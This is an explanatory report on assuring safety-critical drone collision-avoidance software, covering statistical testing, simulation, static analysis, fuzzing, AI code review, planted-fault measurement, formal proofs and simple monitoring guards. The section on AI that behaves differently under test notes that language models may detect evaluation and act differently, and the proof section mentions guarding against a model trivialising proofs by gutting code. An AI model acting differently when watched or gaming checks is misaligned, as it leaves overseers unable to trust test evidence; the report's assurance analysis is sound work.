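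Short tests are much better at ruling out gross errors than at showing that failures are very rare. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) imagine an expert who is 99% sure that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. Before any test, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 95. Nearly all of that comes from the expert's 1% doubt, which in the worst case means that the system never works. After 50 successful demands, the worst-case chance falls to about 1 in 1,750. A pipeline could run 50 realistic encounters on every update within minutes, and an official should require them, but passing them would come nowhere near showing that the fleet's failure rate is as low as 1 in 100,000 encounters.

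### Simulation faster than real time

Simulating 30 million flight hours in a week would require running about 180,000 times faster than real time, for example with 18,000 copies of the simulator each running at ten times normal speed. That would take a lot of computing, but not an impossible amount. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had already simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020.

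Simulating only the encounters would take far less computing time. At one encounter per 100 flight hours, the fleet would need 300,000 encounters without a failure for 95% confidence. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, though on a much simpler algorithm. If an encounter took 1,000 times as long as one of those tests, a 32-core machine would simulate all 300,000 in about eight hours.

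Butler and Finelli recognised this exception. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting their target takes 1.14 million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years for one input an hour and 16 days for one a month. They gave the exception little weight because flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second and slower systems usually take longer to test. Treating a whole encounter as one input avoids this difficulty, but Ladkin and Littlewood require the software to return to a known state between inputs. If the program still holds data about an aircraft from ten minutes earlier, its encounters are not separate trials.

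Cheap computing therefore makes it possible to run enough tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the doubt is then about the simulator and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result is right.

The simulator has to present each situation as often as it occurs in service. Suppose a glider without a radio transponder crosses an aircraft's path once in a million flight hours, and the software always fails to avoid it. That alone is ten times the tolerated rate. If the simulator contains no such gliders, the software could run for a billion simulated hours without failing. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that test and service inputs have identical distributions, "not merely similar" ones. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of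 inputs. The old records don't contain that combination, but it occurs now and then in the new application, and the software then stops doing its job.

Hidden dependencies can also invalidate a simulation. In another of their cases, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

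If an oracle misses failures at random, a longer test can compensate. When it catches only half of them, the fleet needs 60 million hours instead of 30 million. But if it misses a whole class of failure, no test will be long enough. For collision avoidance, a simple oracle could record whether two aircraft came within a set distance of each other, but it would pass a dangerous instruction that happened to do no harm. Better checking slows testing considerably, since Ashmore's software could run about a million cases a second per core without the oracle and 320 with it.

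### AI that behaves differently under test

Even a perfect simulator is of little use if the software behaves differently in it than in real use. Conventional programs have done this. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their emissions only during it, so repeating the test would never have exposed the deception.

A learned component can behave differently in tests and in operation without anyone intending it. A network that recognises aircraft in camera images may have learned to rely on some feature of simulated pictures, such as their sharp edges, and do worse when there is rain on the lens. Large language models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and act differently because of it. If such a model replaced a remote pilot, a long test without failures would still put an upper bound on its failure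 rate in tests, but the official would not know how that related to its failure rate in the air.

More simulated hours would not fix this. The operator could make tests more realistic by replaying recordings from real flights, or could run the new version aboard aircraft in service with its commands disconnected from the controls. The second method supplies real inputs, but only one hour of evidence per flight hour, so collecting enough evidence would again take 75 years. A capable model might also detect that its commands have no effect on the aircraft.

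### Evidence from earlier versions

When an update changes very little, it seems wasteful to discard all the evidence from the previous version. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it an assessor can keep. In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the 95% claim. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, B needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than twice what A needed, because the assessor had a strong prior belief about A's goal but has only a weaker comparison to rely on for B.

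By the same method, a 1% doubt about one update means the example fleet must fly about 2 million more hours without a dangerous failure, which would take five years. If the old version had already flown some 10 million such hours, 99% confidence in the update would be enough on its own, but that record would take 25 years to build. Frequent releases add to the problem, because if each update independently had a 1% chance of making the software worse, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one of a year's 52 weekly updates did so. To carry evidence forward from one version to the next, the operator therefore needs a strong argument that each change is harmless.

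A similar problem arises when unchanged software is used in a new application. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, when the formula requires only 30 million. But an operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so each run from start-up to shutdown counts as one very large input. The new application is very unlikely to repeat those inputs in the same proportions, and they could not see how anyone would show that it did.

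### What a large fleet can show

A larger fleet would gather evidence faster, but flying 30 million hours in one week would take about 780,000 aircraft. People would also be at risk during those flights, since software with exactly the maximum tolerated failure rate would fail dangerously about three times in 30 million hours.

Large fleets can provide much stronger evidence about more common events, such as injury crashes. In September 2026 Waymo published results for more than 270 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. It reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025, a difference far too large to be due to chance. It also reported 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. The analysis is Waymo's own, but an independent study of about 50 million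 miles also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Waymo's September statement counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had no deaths over that distance, it would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. To show that deaths had also fallen by 95%, Waymo would need about 5.5 billion miles without one. The national rate is only a rough comparison, because it covers every kind of road, while Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

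The mileage also mixes many versions of the software. Waymo had reported 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet was adding roughly 4 million a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about three. If a new version drove no better than people do, the difference would probably show in the injury figures within a week or two. To show that one unchanged version was no deadlier than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive it for about 16 months without a death.

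The example fleet's operator could also count lesser events, such as late turns or aircraft passing too close to each other. If the fleet normally had 20 a week, a sudden jump to 60 would be a good reason to stop an update. Estimating a collision rate from these counts is riskier, because common events may have different causes from rare ones. Zhao and colleagues reject a similar shortcut for self-driving cars, in which developers extrapolate from the falling rate of human takeovers and present the result as evidence of safety.

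### Asking less of the software

Failing to demonstrate a very low failure rate does not show that the software is dangerous. Littlewood points out that the service records of recent airliners had borne out the safety claims made before they flew. He adds that equally competent engineers built the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first flight failed. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C used in certifying airliner software, set no failure rates for software because no available method could establish them with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the document then relied on good practice, which provides far less assurance than is needed.

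It can be better to design the surrounding system so that safety depends less on the software. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, experts could not agree that the reactor's software-based protection system would fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, the lowest rate that British guidance at the time let anyone assume for safety-critical software. Bishop and colleagues describe how a review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators accepted the revised figure on other evidence, and realistic tests later supported it with high confidence.

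The fleet's official could similarly restrict the aircraft to airspace where other traffic was so rare that one dangerous failure in 10,000, instead of one in 100, would end in a collision. The authority's limit of one collision per billion hours would then allow one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The fleet could demonstrate that rate in nine months of flying without a dangerous failure, if the operator stopped its weekly software updates.

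## Find out what automated tests, scanners and reviewers miss

If the example fleet keeps its weekly updates, the official depends on the pipeline to stop a bad one before it reaches the aircraft. Each check in the pipeline looks for different things, so its chance of catching a fault depends on the kind of fault.

### Static analysis

A static analyser examines code without running it and warns about patterns that often indicate a mistake, such as using a value before anything has set it. It needs no test cases and can examine every line, but it has no information about what the program is for. If the fleet's software turned left where it should turn right, the code could still contain none of these patterns, and the analyser would not flag the error.

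Early studies reported that these tools found 50% to 95% of bugs, because they counted any warning on a faulty line as a detection. One tool flagged up to 57% of all lines, so it would often have hit a faulty line by chance. Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, used a stricter method. They ran three popular tools on 594 real bugs from 15 Java projects, and the tools produced 5,247 warnings. They kept only warnings that fell on lines the developers later changed or that disappeared after the repair, and inspected the remaining 153 candidates by hand. One warning was about a missing label on a multiplication routine, and the older method would have counted it as a detection even though the routine's real fault was that it mishandled some numbers.

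Together, the three tools detected 27 of the 594 bugs, less than 5%. Habib and Pradel then examined 20 of the missed bugs and found that 14 were specific to the application. For example, a programmer had forgotten to handle a special case, or the error was recognisable only to someone who knew what the code was meant to do.

Static analysers do better on security flaws in C, where programmers manage memory themselves and often make recognisable mistakes. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* tested six analysers on 192 real vulnerabilities, and they missed between 47% and 80%. Combining analysers cut the misses to between 30% and 69%, but raised the share of functions flagged by 15 percentage points.

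Better rules could raise these figures. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023), Mehrpour and LaToza turned issues from manual code reviews into rules and estimated that static analysis might detect up to three-quarters of bugs. But somebody has to recognise each kind of mistake before writing a rule for it.

### Test suites with coverage targets

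A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results against the expected ones. Pipelines often set a coverage target, such as running 80% of the program's statements. But a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. Suppose the fleet's software divides the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed. A test at 50 metres per second would pass and the line would count as covered, but the calculation would fail when two aircraft flew side by side and the closing speed was zero. Coverage also doesn't show when code is missing, such as a rule for gliders that nobody wrote.

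Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how well coverage predicts a test suite's ability to find faults. They took five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines, and made 31,000 suites by randomly selecting from the developers' tests. A tool then made thousands of copies of each program, each with one small fault, such as a changed constant or a reversed condition. A suite "killed" a copy if at least one of its tests failed.

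Larger suites had higher coverage and also detected more of the faulty copies. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detection was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one closely related to the kind DO-178C requires for level A software, predicted detection no better. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested code but is a poor target.

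*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), by Gopinath and colleagues, was presented at the same conference and was more favourable to coverage. It compared whole suites from many different projects and found that statement coverage was the best predictor of how many planted faults a suite would catch. This comparison is closer to an official's situation, because an official usually sees one finished suite per supplier. Low coverage is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but the official cannot tell from high coverage how many faults the suite would miss. In *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?*, the vendor Teamscale found that bug discovery rates for tests of whole systems varied widely, with the lowest at 28.5%.

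### Fuzzing

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and reports any that make it crash, hang or misuse memory. Many fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches and generate more inputs from the ones that reach new code. Fuzzers are good at finding mistakes that test writers would be unlikely to look for, such as a crash when a position message has a length field of minus one.

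A fuzzer needs a sign that the program has failed, such as a crash, but an aircraft can turn the wrong way without its software crashing. Engineers can add rules, such as that no order may reduce the predicted distance between two aircraft, but then the fuzzer finds only violations of the rules they thought of.

Random testing is also slow to find some faults. If a fault appears only when a 32-bit field holds one particular value, random guessing at 10,000 inputs a second would take about five days on average to find it. For a 64-bit field, it would take 58 million years. Some fuzzers shorten the search by extracting such values from the program, but a fault that depends on several minutes of earlier traffic remains hard to trigger.

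A billion fuzzed inputs without a crash do not establish a failure rate either. Ladkin and Littlewood required a statistical test to choose inputs as often as they occur in flight, and a fuzzer does not do this. AI models have since found serious flaws that fuzzing missed. According to *SWE-Test* (2026), Anthropic's security researchers reported that models could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested code, even after years of refined fuzzing.

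### Review by AI models

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change and the surrounding code, then comments on what looks wrong. It can infer from names and descriptions what the code is meant to do, so it can find some of the application-specific faults that static analysers miss.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) investigated whether AI could both write and review code with little human supervision. They collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The AI reviewers were not told that the changes contained bugs. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. Each Opus 5 review took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

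The best model caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. On 800 changes from a large company's private code, the models did up to 25.5% worse, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. After allowing for size and other factors, the odds of detection were about half as high when the change was itself a bug fix, as many of the fleet's weekly updates would be.

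Other benchmarks report lower figures. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI tools identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught about a third of known defects, though two of the three systems tested could not run code or use tools, which may explain part of the gap. The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but detected only 8.1% of the known defects, so a team that judged it by its comments would greatly overestimate how many defects it catches.

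*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. The models detected between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and all eight missed the same 23. On average, they found nearly three-quarters of the memory errors but only about half of the logic errors. A wrong avoidance manoeuvre would more likely come from a logic error than a memory error.

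In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file containing the flaw but described a different problem. One nine-line change to the program curl left a request pointing to memory that the program might already have released. Four models reported instead that the program failed to release the memory, which is almost the opposite fault. A developer who investigated that report and found nothing wrong might approve the change with more confidence.

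AI agents can already find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities in real software without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field. When one system examined a production codebase in October, 94.5% of its reports were true. That is much better than in May, when *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found high rates of false alarms in eight models with access to the source code. But the official also needs to know what share of the flaws the system reported, which the 94.5% doesn't measure. A reviewer that reported one real flaw out of 100 and nothing else would score 100% for true reports.

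### Vulnerability scans and the PHP flaws

A vulnerability scanner looks up the version of each component in its catalogue of known weaknesses. A configuration scanner compares the system's settings with a checklist, for example to find accounts that still have a default password. Neither can report a weakness that is missing from its list.

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that AI had helped to find (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). The flaws let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. They were more than a decade old (Whittaker, *PHP had a rough week for security*, 2026). Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). On the day of that attempt,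 a scanner that relied on published flaws could have given a vulnerable server a clean report.

Earlier human checks had not removed the flaws either. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP through manual code review and tests of the running program, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). The auditors reported 27 vulnerabilities but viewed the code positively overall, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. A limited budget narrowed the audit's scope, so the auditors may never have examined the faulty parts.

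Whittaker adds that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but believed nobody could exploit them, and the bugs stayed in place. In 2026 a team at Calif used AI to build working attacks. The earlier mistake was therefore partly one of judgement, because people knew about the bugs but underestimated them. An official who has accepted a list of minor weaknesses should have someone re-examine it when better tools appear.

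### Weapon systems that officials believed secure

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined the results of security tests on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing, often with simple tools. One team of two gained access to a system in an hour and full control in a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one programme, engineers corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses identified in an earlier assessment.

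Many officials nevertheless believed that their systems were secure. Officials at one agency had no test results to support this and instead listed the security controls they had applied. One intrusion detector correctly identified the testers' activity, but operators had learned to ignore it because it was always "red". Scanning could also be dangerous. It made parts of some systems shut down, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons. The fleet's operator should therefore scan aircraft only on the ground.

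The evidence does not establish that authorising officials had approved insecure weapons. GAO withheld the names of the systems for security reasons, so an outsider cannot check which of them held an ATO. Many had not yet entered service, and the Department of Defense had adopted its Risk Management Framework only in 2014. *Audit of Cybersecurity Requirements for Weapon Systems* (2021), by the department's inspector general, found that all five weapon systems it examined had an ATO, but nothing links them to GAO's cases. One of the five, which protects aircraft from missiles, had obtained its ATO only in 2019, after more than a decade in service. GAO's findings are good evidence that a system can have a list of controls and still have serious weaknesses, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in systems with an ATO.

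DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* describes similar results from the 2018 financial year. The Pentagon's operational test office monitored more than 70 cybersecurity tests across 38 programmes, and testers still found mission-critical weaknesses. In a growing number of cases, the office's "red teams", who play the attackers, had more difficulty breaking in or keeping their access, because defences had improved but also because some teams had lacked time to prepare. The office also found that a few decades-old systems, which many people considered safe from modern attacks, had later technology updates that the original security plan didn't cover and that might let an attacker in.

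### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that one of the fleet's updates in 100 would introduce a dangerous fault, and that a check catches a share d of such faults and never stops a good update. The chance that an update which passes the check still contains a dangerous fault is:

0.01(1 − d) / [0.01(1 − d) + 0.99]

| Share of dangerous faults caught | Chance that a passed update contains one | Chance of at least one in 52 passed updates |
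|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 41% |
| 5% | 0.95% | 39% |
| 72% | 0.28% | 14% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 2.6% |

An official who does not know the check's miss rate cannot tell which row applies, because a clean report looks the same in every row. The 5% is close to the result for the static analysers that Habib and Pradel tested, and the 72% is close to the result for the best AI reviewer of open-source code. But those studies covered ordinary bugs, and the rates for dangerous faults in collision-avoidance software could be quite different.

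### Estimating the miss rate by planting faults

The operator can measure the pipeline's miss rate by planting faults on purpose:

1. Engineers choose faults from past incidents and the hazard analysis, such as swapping left and right or using an out-of-date position.
2. They put each fault into a separate copy of an ordinary update, without telling the people who run the checks. They keep these copies well away from the release system, since a planted fault that reached an aircraft would be a real one.
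3. They confirm in simulation that each fault causes dangerous behaviour.
4. They run the full pipeline and count the misses separately for each kind of fault.

The third step matters because some planted faults don't change what the program does. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed this was true of every fault that a program's full test suite missed. That was reasonable for comparing smaller suites, but it would make an estimate of the miss rate meaningless, because the full suite would score 100% by definition. In one program they studied, the assumption excluded 9,630 of 27,565 planted faults.

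The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of planted faults. If a check catches 72 out of 100, its true detection rate is probably between 63% and 80%. If it catches 30 out of 30, its miss rate could still be nearly 10%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300 planted faults, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free hours.

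Planted faults also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose engineers plant 100 faults, and the checks find 80 of them along with 12 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the software had about 15 real faults, and about three remain.

Real faults may well be harder to find than planted ones. Mutation tools mostly make small changes to single lines, whereas many of the bugs that Habib and Pradel's tools missed came from misunderstanding the application. Gopinath and Holmes, from the rival coverage studies of 2014, later worked with Chen and others on this problem. They proposed a way to assess how well a set of test goals, such as detecting planted faults, represents a given real fault (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020).

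Using the fleet's own past bugs would be more realistic, and the Microsoft study by Yang and colleagues advises developers to build such a benchmark from their own code. The operator should use the original changes that introduced the bugs. Undoing a later repair is easier, but it produces a change centred on the faulty code, which may give the reviewer a hint. The benchmark would also include only bugs that somebody eventually found. As *SWE-Test* points out, nobody can list every vulnerability in a program, so a detection rate for known ones is biased.

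A measured rate can go out of date too. The Microsoft study found that some newer AI models caught more bugs overall but missed some that older models had caught. The operator should repeat the measurement whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Errors in the requirements

The other checks, like the tests, can miss a wrong specification. Suppose the specification requires an aircraft to start turning when other traffic is 1,000 metres away, and the aircraft needs eight seconds to get clear. It has ten seconds if the two are closing at 100 metres per second, but only five at 200.

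Tests based on the specification check for a turn at 1,000 metres, and they pass with full coverage. The static analyser finds no suspicious pattern, the fuzzer causes no crash, and the scanner finds no match in its catalogue. An AI reviewer that compares the code with the specification finds that they agree. A machine-checked proof that the code meets the specification would also succeed.

To find the error, the operator needs a check that does not assume the specification is correct. A simulation that measures the distance between aircraft could reveal the error if the simulated traffic includes fast aircraft. Pilots, safety engineers or an AI model could also review the specification, although the AI benchmarks above measure how well models find faults in code rather than in specifications.

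The operator can also test reviewers by planting faults. Engineers could delete a requirement from a copy of the specification, or change a distance from 2,000 metres to 1,000, and count how often the reviewers notice.

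## Prove a small part and let it guard the rest

A machine-checked proof covers every input a program may receive, whereas tests and fuzzers try only some of them. A pipeline can check a proof as automatically as it runs a test suite, so automated checks can provide high assurance. Few projects used to attempt such proofs because they took so long to write. AI models can now do most of the writing, so officials can reasonably ask for proofs more often.

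### How a machine-checked proof works

A machine-checked proof needs a specification, a proof and a checker. The specification is a mathematical statement of what the program must do. Suppose the fleet's software must never order a descent when an aircraft is below 150 metres. A small routine receives the altitude and the vertical speed that the rest of the software requests. If the altitude is below 150 metres and the requested speed is negative, the routine sends zero to the controls. Otherwise it passes the request on unchanged. The specification is that the routine sends a speed of zero or more for every altitude below 150 metres and every request.

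The proof goes through the cases. Below 150 metres, the routine sends zero if the request is negative and passes the request on if it is zero or more. Both outcomes satisfy the specification, and there is no other case. If each input is a 64-bit number, the routine has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible combinations of inputs, far too many to test one by one.

Programs that run for hours usually also need an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step keeps true. Engineers who prove both conditions know the statement holds however long the program runs.

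The checker is a small program that confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic, no matter who wrote it. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if an AI model invents nonsense, the checker will reject the invalid proof and the model will have to try again. Human checking is far slower. Mathematicians took months to verify the 129 pages of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Proofs about software can run to more than a million lines.

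A checker is also a program, so it can have faults. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its developers proved the checker sound, but their proof assumed that the compiled checker would behave on real hardware as the mathematics described. They therefore ran it beside an unverified checker on about 64 million deliberately altered proofs. The unverified checker had several faults, including some that could halt the machine if the kernel was set to stop on a warning. The proven checker did not crash or hang on any of the altered proofs.

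An official who receives a proof therefore still has to trust the logic, the checker and the specification. People write specifications in a readable language, and a tool translates them for the checker. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, warns that a fault in this tool could lead the checker to accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Twenty person-years and a few weeks

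The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. The kernel has 8,700 lines of code and its proof has 200,000, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Verification therefore covered about 435 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take some 2,300 person-years to verify.

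In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company's AI model, Claude, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use. Anthropic did the work in a few weeks with a company called Theorem, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

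The seL4 team proved that its kernel does what a detailed specification requires, whereas most of the library proofs show only that certain programs do not crash. The verification of xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, is a closer comparison to seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to write a proof of about 1.6 million lines. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop their method. Even if both had worked on nothing else, that would be less than one person-year.

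They laid out the overall plan themselves, helped to design the intermediate specifications, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports a similar division of work in verifying parts of a data-compression library. Agents wrote the proofs, taking 1,595 sessions for one component, while people kept authority over the specifications.

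Authorising officials therefore have much less reason than before to accept cost as an excuse for leaving a small, critical component unproved. Someone who understands the hazard still has to decide what to prove.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

The project avoided writing specifications by hand. Many open-source libraries already have fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that pass a fuzzer's input to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain that the project turned each harness into a theorem that the compiled program never crashes. The proofs cover 239 such harnesses, under these conditions:

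- The input is smaller than 64 megabytes. This limit is a setting, and the project could raise it by repeating the proof.
- The program is self-contained, runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and has a fixed amount of memory.
- It runs on a RISC-V processor under Linux, and both behave as the mathematical models describe.

Under those conditions, the program finishes normally, without using memory invalidly or failing any check written into the harness. Some harnesses contain stronger checks, for example that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original.

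The work also found hundreds of bugs, including some that appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer would be unlikely to try. Claude repaired the bugs it found and then proved the repaired version. A model could make the proof trivial by rewriting a program so that it did almost nothing and could not crash. To discourage that, the project penalised repairs, rewarded proofs of which inputs a repair affected, and audited all the changes.

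A harness normally makes one fixed series of calls to its library, and the proof covers only that series. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that opens a block of data, reads from it and closes it. The read routine should never return more data than remains, but it mistakenly checks each request against the block's total size. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, where the remaining data equals the total, so the proof succeeds. But if an ordinary program requests 40 bytes of a 64-byte block and then 40 more, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

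Lim and colleagues found that the harnesses for 29 of the libraries used an average of 22.1% of the functions available to other programs. For one web-server library, the figure was 0.7%. They also built harnesses that can make any permitted series of calls, and these use 89.3% of the functions on average. Proving them is harder, because the prover has to find an invariant for each library, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the data". The researchers have published the new harnesses as open challenges.

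Suppose the fleet's software uses one of the 123 libraries to decode position reports from other aircraft. The official should ask whether the harness decodes a single report or a long series of them, because the software will decode a long series in flight. The aircraft may also use a different processor. In the same month, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a similar proof for a program on x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers. x86 processors are harder to model than RISC-V ones but much more widely used.

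### Where verified software still fails

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. The systems' developers had proved them correct, but the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was an error in the protocols that the developers had verified. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the layer that exchanges messages with the operating system. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

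More recent work has also found problems outside the proof itself. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6 and another in the RISC-V model their proof depended on, even though that model comes from the organisation responsible for the RISC-V design. If they had missed the bug in the model, they might have proved that the kernel worked on a processor slightly different from the real one.

For aircraft, wrong specifications have been a greater danger than software that doesn't meet its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, state that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. Developers check this mainly with code reviews, static analysis and tests, which are slow and expensive to do to aviation standards. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all the failures to the requirements, or to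 the hazard analysis and assumptions behind them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. The designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor, so a proof that MCAS met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

This record limits what an official can expect proofs to add, because they strengthen a step that aviation already does well. An operator who replaced aviation's slow reviews with a weekly release pipeline could no longer rely on that record, and rerunning a proof with every release could restore some of the lost confidence. The proof would not reduce the chance that the specification is wrong, that the sensors or processor behave differently from the model, or that nearby unverified code causes harm.

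### The case for a guard

Even with AI to write proofs, the fleet's operator could not verify all of its software. A learned component that recognises aircraft in camera images has no complete specification to prove it against. For the conventional parts, engineers would have to specify good behaviour in every kind of encounter and revise that specification as the software changed. The operator could instead leave the complex software unproved and add a guard, a simple component that monitors it and overrides it when it is about to do something dangerous.

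Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for this design. Tests alone cannot show that failures are extremely rare, so they want engineers to understand almost completely how a critical system works. They consider this infeasible at present for learned components. It is therefore better to trust those components as little as possible and rely on evidence about something simpler. Engineers took the same approach years ago when they put off-the-shelf software of uncertain quality into critical systems.

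The main alternative is to make the AI itself trustworthy, through careful training, internal restrictions and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in this when done well, and they expect most real designs to combine the two approaches. But they object to relying on adjustments to a model to remedy that model's failures, which they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse.

A guard can be much simpler than the software it monitors because it has less to do. The fleet's main software has to avoid traffic while saving fuel, keeping to its route and recording data for engineers, but the guard only has to keep the aircraft out of danger. Similarly, protection systems in nuclear plants enforce limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature without needing detailed information about what is happening in the reactor's core.

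The guard also has to be safe from the software it guards. If both run on one computer, a memory error in the complex software could overwrite the guard. A verified kernel helps, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that no ordinary program can corrupt the memory of the xv6 kernel. However, they did not prove that every program keeps making progress, so the guard could still fail in an encounter because it never got its turn on the processor. A separate processor with its own power supply avoids the problem.

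Engineers need separate evidence of how long the guard can take to run. If they run it many times and the slowest run takes 4 milliseconds, an untried combination of inputs might still take 6. Static timing analysis instead calculates an upper limit from models of the code and the processor, and that limit might be 9 milliseconds. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, explain that such limits can be much higher than any measured time, so a designer who uses them wastes some of the processor's capacity. That waste is acceptable for a small guard.

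### The Littlewood–Rushby bound

Multiplying the failure rates of the main software and its guard gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are independent. If each fails in 1 encounter in 1,000, they would then fail together in 1 in a million. But some encounters are hard for any software, such as one with a fast aircraft that turns at the last moment. If both components failed in exactly the same encounters, they would fail together in 1 in 1,000, and the guard would add nothing. Burns and Littlewood report that experiments with separately written versions of the same program have shown that their failures are not independent, although using several versions still brought considerable benefits.

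Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way round this for a guard so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in service. They replaced the guard's failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect:

P(both fail) ≤ P(main software fails and guard is imperfect) = P(main software fails) × P(guard is imperfect)

The first step holds because a perfect guard never fails, so both components can fail together only if the guard is imperfect. The second step depends on the guard being either perfect or imperfect from the day engineers finish it. A hard encounter makes both components more likely to fail, but it doesn't change whether the guard is perfect. If the main software is known to fail in 1 encounter in 1,000, learning that the guard has a flaw somewhere does not change the chance that the main software will fail in the next encounter.

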